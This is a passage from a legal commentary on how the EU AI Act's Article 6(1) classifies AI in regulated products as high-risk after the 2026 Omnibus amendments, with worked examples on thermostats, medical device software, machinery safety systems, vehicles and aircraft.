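Quality management raises a similar problem. The Omnibus added to Article 43(3) that an assessment of the provider's quality management system "shall also be undertaken", and it refers to provisions of Annex VII that assign this assessment to a notified body. Read alone, this would bring a notified body into every case and make module A useless for high-risk products. The text contains no express limit, but it makes more sense to apply those provisions only where a notified body is already involved, since the same paragraph preserves the manufacturer's choice of procedure.

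### Whether the AI standards exist

The standards-based option cannot yet be used for high-risk AI. The first European standard written for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. (The October date in the European Parliament's briefing is therefore the date of the reference. The standards bodies had published the standard itself by the end of July.)

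Since October, a provider that follows EN 18286 has been able to benefit from a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. But the standard covers quality management, a duty under Article 17 in Section 3 of Chapter III, while the option in Article 43(3) depends on the requirements for the AI system itself in Section 2. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite, the rest of which was still in development in October. Common specifications do not fill the gap either, since Recital 40 of the Omnibus lists them among the tools whose delay justified postponing the high-risk rules.

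Manufacturers do not need the option yet, because until 2 August 2028 they can use module A under toy law alone for a toy with AI. From that date, toymakers with high-risk AI will need a notified body if any Section 2 requirement still lacks both a standard referenced in the Official Journal and a common specification.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together. Under Recital 21, these should build on the harmonised standards already referenced under the two sets of laws, so they are likely to come even later.

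#### Whether enough notified bodies will be ready

If the standards are late, more manufacturers will depend on notified bodies, which need authority to assess AI. Under the amended Article 43(3), a body that already works under a Section A law may check whether products meet the AI Act's requirements if its existing notification shows that it meets certain conditions in Article 31. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

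It is unclear what happens after that date. Recital 18 describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the Annex I duties begin. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time could presumably keep using it while waiting for a decision. This is the better reading because an article prevails over a recital, and it also avoids a gap just when manufacturers will need the assessments.

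### Third-party checks that do not count

Under Article 6(1c), which the Omnibus inserted, a product does not meet the second condition if the law requires third-party assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety". The paragraph names two such risks, problems with the distribution of radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference, where these do not affect health and safety.

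An assessment required because interference could stop a pacemaker would count, since that is a health risk, but one required because interference could make a neighbour's radio crackle would not. The word "solely" also limits the exclusion, so a product still meets the condition if the law requires a notified body for both spectrum use and physical safety.

In its draft guidelines, the Commission had partly achieved this by suggesting that the concept of a safety component excludes interests such as radio spectrum and electromagnetic compatibility. The new paragraph instead attaches the exclusion to the second condition, so it also applies to AI systems that are themselves products.

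The Commission's draft lists the environment, alongside health and safety, among the public interests that can justify enhanced scrutiny. This passage is also out of date, because under Article 6(1c) an assessment required only for environmental reasons no longer counts towards high-risk classification unless the environmental risk also threatens people's health.

### A smart thermostat, step by step

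Radio equipment shows why the exclusion was needed. The Radio Equipment Directive covers almost every product that communicates by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A manufacturer can always use module A for the safety requirements, but can use it for the requirement on efficient use of radio spectrum only if it applies harmonised standards. On the Commission's reading of optional module A, the spectrum rule alone could have brought a wide range of connected devices within the second condition.

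Take a Wi-Fi thermostat with AI that learns a household's routine and sets the temperature accordingly.

1. The thermostat is radio equipment, so an Annex I law covers it, and the AI is a component of it.
2. Like the boiler's heating scheduler, the AI serves comfort and efficiency and is harmless if it fails, so it is not a safety component. The Commission's own example ends here, with the AI outside the high-risk class.
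3. Now suppose the manufacturer also sells the AI as protection against dangerous overheating in a nursery. That is a safety function, so the AI meets the first condition.
4. The directive's safety requirements allow module A unconditionally, so they do not require a third party.
5. The spectrum requirements may call for a notified body, but Article 6(1c) disregards an assessment required only for that reason.

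The nursery thermostat is therefore a regulated product with an AI safety component, but its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1). This follows from the decision to rely on existing product law.

#### Cybersecurity requirements

The directive's cybersecurity rules do not change this result. Since August 2025, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks, and many such devices must also protect personal data or guard against fraud. As with spectrum, a manufacturer can use module A for these requirements only if it applies harmonised standards. The relevant standards, the EN 18031 series, have restrictions. For example, a manufacturer that lets users operate a device without a password cannot rely fully on the standards and needs a notified body.

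A thermostat could fail to qualify for module A for this reason. But the assessment would be meant to protect networks, data or money, not health and safety, so Article 6(1c) should exclude it. A hacker who takes control of a heating system might endanger the people in the house, which could help to show that the AI is a safety component. But Article 6(1c) depends on why the directive requires the assessment, and that danger doesn't change the reason.

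The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will take over much of this field from December 2027. Its third-party assessment procedures cannot satisfy the second condition, because the Act is not listed in Annex I.

The Radio Equipment Directive will therefore seldom make AI high-risk. One possible exception is its requirement that certain devices support access to emergency services. This requirement does concern people's safety, and manufacturers can use module A for it only if they apply harmonised standards. A device may also fall under a second Annex I law. If the manufacturer builds the thermostat into a gas boiler and lets its AI control the burner, the AI becomes a component of a gas appliance, and gas appliances always require a notified body.

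## How the rule works for medical devices, machinery, vehicles and aircraft

Most medical software needs assessment by a notified body for safety reasons, while few radio products do. Medical devices are therefore likely to be one of the largest groups of high-risk AI under Article 6(1).

### Medical devices: the class decides

Two Section A laws cover medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) applies to devices for use on or by patients, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) applies to tests on samples such as blood. AI software with its own medical purpose is normally a device itself, so whether it is high-risk depends only on whether its class requires assessment by a notified body.

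Rule 11 in Annex VIII to the MDR sets the class of most medical software:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
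- All other software is class I.

Some apps use temperature readings and cycle dates to predict fertile days for couples trying to conceive. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities agree on guidance, has used this kind of app as an example of class I software. The manufacturer assesses the app alone, so its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1). An app that analyses photographs of a rash to help a doctor choose between two mild skin conditions is in class IIa because it informs a diagnosis. A notified body must assess it, so its AI is high-risk.

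The intended purpose can matter more than the technology. If the first company started selling its fertility app for contraception, Rule 15 would put the app in class IIb, and the same algorithm would become high-risk.

In June 2025, the MDCG and the AI Board, which brings together the member states' AI representatives, published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6 / AIB 2025-1). It applies the same two conditions and states that high-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR or IVDR. The Omnibus came later but did not change how device classes affect high-risk status under Article 6(1).

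| Device | Notified body | Second condition of Article 6(1) |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I | No | Not met |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | For those aspects only | Probably met |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Met |
| IVDR class A | No | Not met |
| IVDR class A, if sterile | For sterility only | Probably met |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Met |
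| Made and used in-house by a hospital | No | Probably not met |

The entries marked "probably" include devices such as a hospital weighing scale, which can be a class I device with a measuring function. Such a scale probably counts because Article 6(1) requires only that the product undergo third-party assessment, not that the assessment cover the AI. The European Commission also counts procedures in which a notified body checks only the production stage. There is some doubt because the notified body checks only whether the scale measures accurately, so it may never look at the AI. The exclusion in Article 6(1c) doesn't help the manufacturer much, since a wrong measurement or a contaminated instrument is a risk to health. AI built into the scale could still be high-risk only if it is a safety component.

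Article 5(5) of both regulations exempts devices that a hospital or other health institution makes and uses itself from most of the rules, including assessment by a notified body. The institution must meet several conditions, such as justifying why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs.

A hospital's own diagnostic AI is probably outside Article 6(1), even if a company selling an identical tool would have a high-risk system. The hospital's position differs from that of a toymaker that uses module A to opt out of third-party assessment, which is otherwise the default. The toymaker has to apply harmonised standards instead, which the Commission treats as equivalent scrutiny, whereas the in-house exemption requires no comparable substitute. The hospital's tool could still be high-risk under Annex III, which covers the triage of emergency patients.

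### Combining the device rules with the AI Act

The maker of the rash app already has a risk management process, a quality management system and a technical file, because the MDR requires them. Three provisions of the AI Act let it build on these:

- Article 8(2) allows it to integrate the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into what it already does under the MDR.
- Article 9(10) allows it to combine AI risk management with its existing risk procedures.
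- Article 17(3) allows it to include the AI Act's quality management elements in its existing system.

The company still has to do the additional work the AI Act requires. For instance, its MDR risk file should already cover a wrong diagnosis, but Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to examine its training data for bias, such as too few photographs of dark skin. The Commission must publish guidelines on using the three provisions by 1 August 2027.

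The delegated acts under Article 2(13), due a day later, could go further and remove some duties. They can do this only where the product's own law gives equivalent protection, so the Commission has to compare the two laws duty by duty. The MDR's risk management rules could plausibly count as equivalent. Its data rules are less likely to, because the MDR has nothing as specific as Article 10 of the AI Act. The delegated acts cannot remove the conformity assessment in Article 43 or the post-market monitoring in Article 72.

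Manufacturers may not know the outcome until late. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day, the act may not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the duties begin.

#### Notified bodies

The notified body that checks the rash app under the MDR can also use its interim power to check it against the AI Act's requirements. To do so, it must meet the conditions in Article 31(4), (5), (10) and (11). Paragraphs 4 and 5 concern independence from the provider and from the design of the system. Paragraphs 10 and 11 concern competence, including having enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI.

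The Omnibus is also meant to make it easier for these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act, which they must do by 28 January 2028. A body that works under several Section A laws has to apply only once, and its AI Act designation covers all of them. Where the sector's law provides for it, the body can also combine its sectoral and AI Act applications in a single procedure.

The application must use codes from the new Annex XIV to specify what the body is competent to assess. A body that wanted to assess the rash app would need AIP 0111, the code for medical devices, and AIH 0204, the code for machine learning that processes images and video. The product codes start at 0102 because the machinery law, formerly the first in Section A, is no longer there.

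### Machinery: two lists and an undefined word

The new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex I has two parts, which list the machines and related products that face stricter assessment.

Part A lists six categories, and Article 25(2) requires a notified body to assess products in all of them. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. For that machinery, the requirement applies only to the built-in system.

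Part B includes certain saws and presses as well as protective devices that detect people. Under Article 25(3), their manufacturers can use module A only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of unlisted machinery can use module A without that condition.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product on either list or is itself a listed product. For Part B, this classification depends on how the Commission interprets optional module A.

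The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term most naturally means a system that keeps changing after it goes into use, which would exclude the many models that developers train once and then freeze. But the words "partially" and "using machine learning approaches" partly support a wider reading, and a frozen model can be just as hard to inspect. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body for either kind of system.

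### A vision system in a robot cell

The Commission's examples of safety components include an AI camera system that watches an industrial robot's fenced cell and stops the robot when a person enters.

1. The robot cell is machinery, so an Annex I law covers it. If a supplier sells the vision system separately as a safety component, the Machinery Regulation covers the system as a product too.
2. The purpose of the system is to prevent injury. That is a safety function, so a vision system that is only a component meets the first condition. One that is itself a product meets it without this step.
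3. The second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation's lists, and here the answer varies with how the system learns and who sells it.

| Vision system | Sold separately | Built in by the machine's manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving | Part A, so high-risk | Part A, so high-risk |
| Not self-evolving | Part B, so high-risk on the Commission's reading | Not high-risk, unless the machine itself is on a list |

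The bottom right-hand cell is awkward because industrial robots are on neither list, and the Part B category covers protective devices sold as products. If a robot manufacturer builds in its own frozen model, the lists don't seem to require third-party assessment, but the same model would be a high-risk system if a supplier sold it separately. The opening words of Article 6(1) make separate sale irrelevant, but they don't change what the Machinery Regulation requires.

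Ordinary forklift trucks, the trade unions' example, are not on the lists either, so a built-in emergency brake with a frozen model might not be high-risk, although it is clearly a safety component.

4. If the vision system is high-risk, its manufacturer would have had to apply Chapter III of the AI Act while machinery was in Section A. Since July 2026 machinery has been in Section B, so the manufacturer has to wait for new requirements in the Machinery Regulation.

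### What the move to Section B changed

The Omnibus gives machinery a stronger version of the Section B model than other sectors have. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, along with its rules on quality management, keeping logs, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for Section A products.

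Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards or common specifications, a manufacturer can rely on those under the AI Act to show compliance. This option is of little use so far, because most of the AI Act standards are unfinished and the machinery requirements they are supposed to satisfy are still to come.

The argument for the move is that two laws would otherwise regulate the same machine. For Section A products, Article 43(3) already makes the AI Act check part of the product assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, therefore overstates the problem when it says the move avoids separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The overlap between the two laws' requirements is a more genuine problem. For example, both the Machinery Regulation and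 the AI Act have rules on recording data from some AI safety systems.

Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that the move replaces clear requirements with a regime whose details are unknown. They also object that manufacturers have no equivalent AI rules in the meantime, and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

The AI Act's duties for Annex I products do not begin until August 2028, which weakens the objection about the interim. Machinery would have had no binding high-risk requirements before then even if it had stayed in Section A.

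Nor is the Machinery Regulation silent on AI. From 20 January 2027, its Annex III will require manufacturers to do the following for machinery with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy:

- include hazards that may arise as the system's behaviour evolves in the risk assessment
- prevent the machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space
- enable it to record data on safety-related decisions, and have that data kept for a year
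- make it possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

Connected machines will also need protection against corruption of their safety software. These rules would help an authority investigate a failed brake like the one Ståhl and Romani describe, if the brake's AI is self-evolving. They do not give the driver or a safety representative access to the data, and they contain nothing like the AI Act's requirements on training data and bias.

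A delay by the Commission would be a more serious concern. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the delegated acts, or four if either extends the period, so the Commission has to adopt them by about April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. It has already missed its deadline for the classification guidelines. If it misses this one too, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to products such as high-risk robots in the meantime, although they will apply to high-risk lift doors. EUROGIP also expects the effect of the reform to depend on what the delegated acts contain.

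### Vehicles and aircraft

Older Section B sectors have no such deadline. For example, the Commission calls a car's lane assistance system a safety component. A car needs type approval, in which a national authority approves the model after tests, and this outside check presumably meets the second condition. If so, the system is high-risk, but this affects the carmaker only through future vehicle rules. Article 107 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account in certain delegated acts on vehicle approval, and Article 109 does the same for technical rules on automated vehicles.

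In aviation, the 2024 Act applied this duty to only some of the Commission's rule-making powers. In 2026, EU lawmakers extended it to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, covering matters such as air operations and aerodromes. They described the change as a technical correction.

In aviation, the Commission's duty to take the AI Act's requirements into account is wider than Article 6(1). Annex I lists the civil aviation regulation only for unmanned aircraft, so AI in an airliner is not high-risk under Article 6(1). But the duty applies to any AI system that is a "safety component" within the meaning of the Act, so the Commission must consider the requirements for an airliner's AI as well as a drone's.

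The Omnibus also lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, under the new Article 60a. A carmaker could use such a test to check its system against Articles 8 to 15 before any of those requirements become part of vehicle law. The member state must first set up a framework for the tests and notify the Commission of it.

### Whether medical devices will follow machinery

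The European Parliament wanted to apply the Section B model to every product. Its position of 26 March 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, would have deleted Section A and moved all its laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, to Section B. Parliament argued that overlapping rules raise costs without necessarily protecting anyone better.

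Under the Parliament's proposal, Section B would have worked differently from how it works for cars. The Parliament proposed adding a clause to each of twelve product laws so that the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 would count as essential requirements of that law. Manufacturers would not have had to wait for the Commission to write new requirements, and the Commission could not have gone beyond those in Section 2. For machinery, this would have avoided the risk of a late delegated act. But the clause covered only Section 2, whereas the final machinery text also includes quality management and incident reporting.

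Negotiators agreed to move only machinery. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a law firm commentary updated on the day of the deal, concludes that the plan to move medical devices "will therefore not be implemented". That conclusion is too strong, because a separate bill to move them is still before the Parliament and the Council.

The bill is the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices, dated 16 December 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, it would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, and the high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if a delegated or implementing act applied them. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said the bill would move the AI Act's requirements into Annex I of the two regulations, the Regulatory Affairs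 Professionals Society (RAPS) reported. Gleiss Lutz describes a looser arrangement, in which the Commission would have to take the requirements into account when it adopts delegated or implementing acts.

| Arrangement | How the AI Act's requirements reach the manufacturer | Commission act needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Section A, including medical devices today | Directly | No |
| Machinery since July 2026 | The Commission must reflect them in the Machinery Regulation | Yes, applying by 2 August 2028 |
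| Vehicles and aircraft | The Commission must take them into account | Yes, with no deadline |
| Parliament's position of March 2026 | They count as essential requirements of each product law | No |
| Proposed MDR and IVDR revision | The Commission must take them into account | Yes |

Under the proposed revision, the rash app would still be high-risk as long as it remained in class IIa, but its manufacturer would no longer have to apply Chapter III directly. If lawmakers also moved some software down to class I, the AI in that software would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1).

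The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version of the bill that keeps most of the original, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. It is unclear whether the committee kept the change to Annex I. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council has an equal say, so the Parliament's vote alone cannot move medical devices out of Section A.
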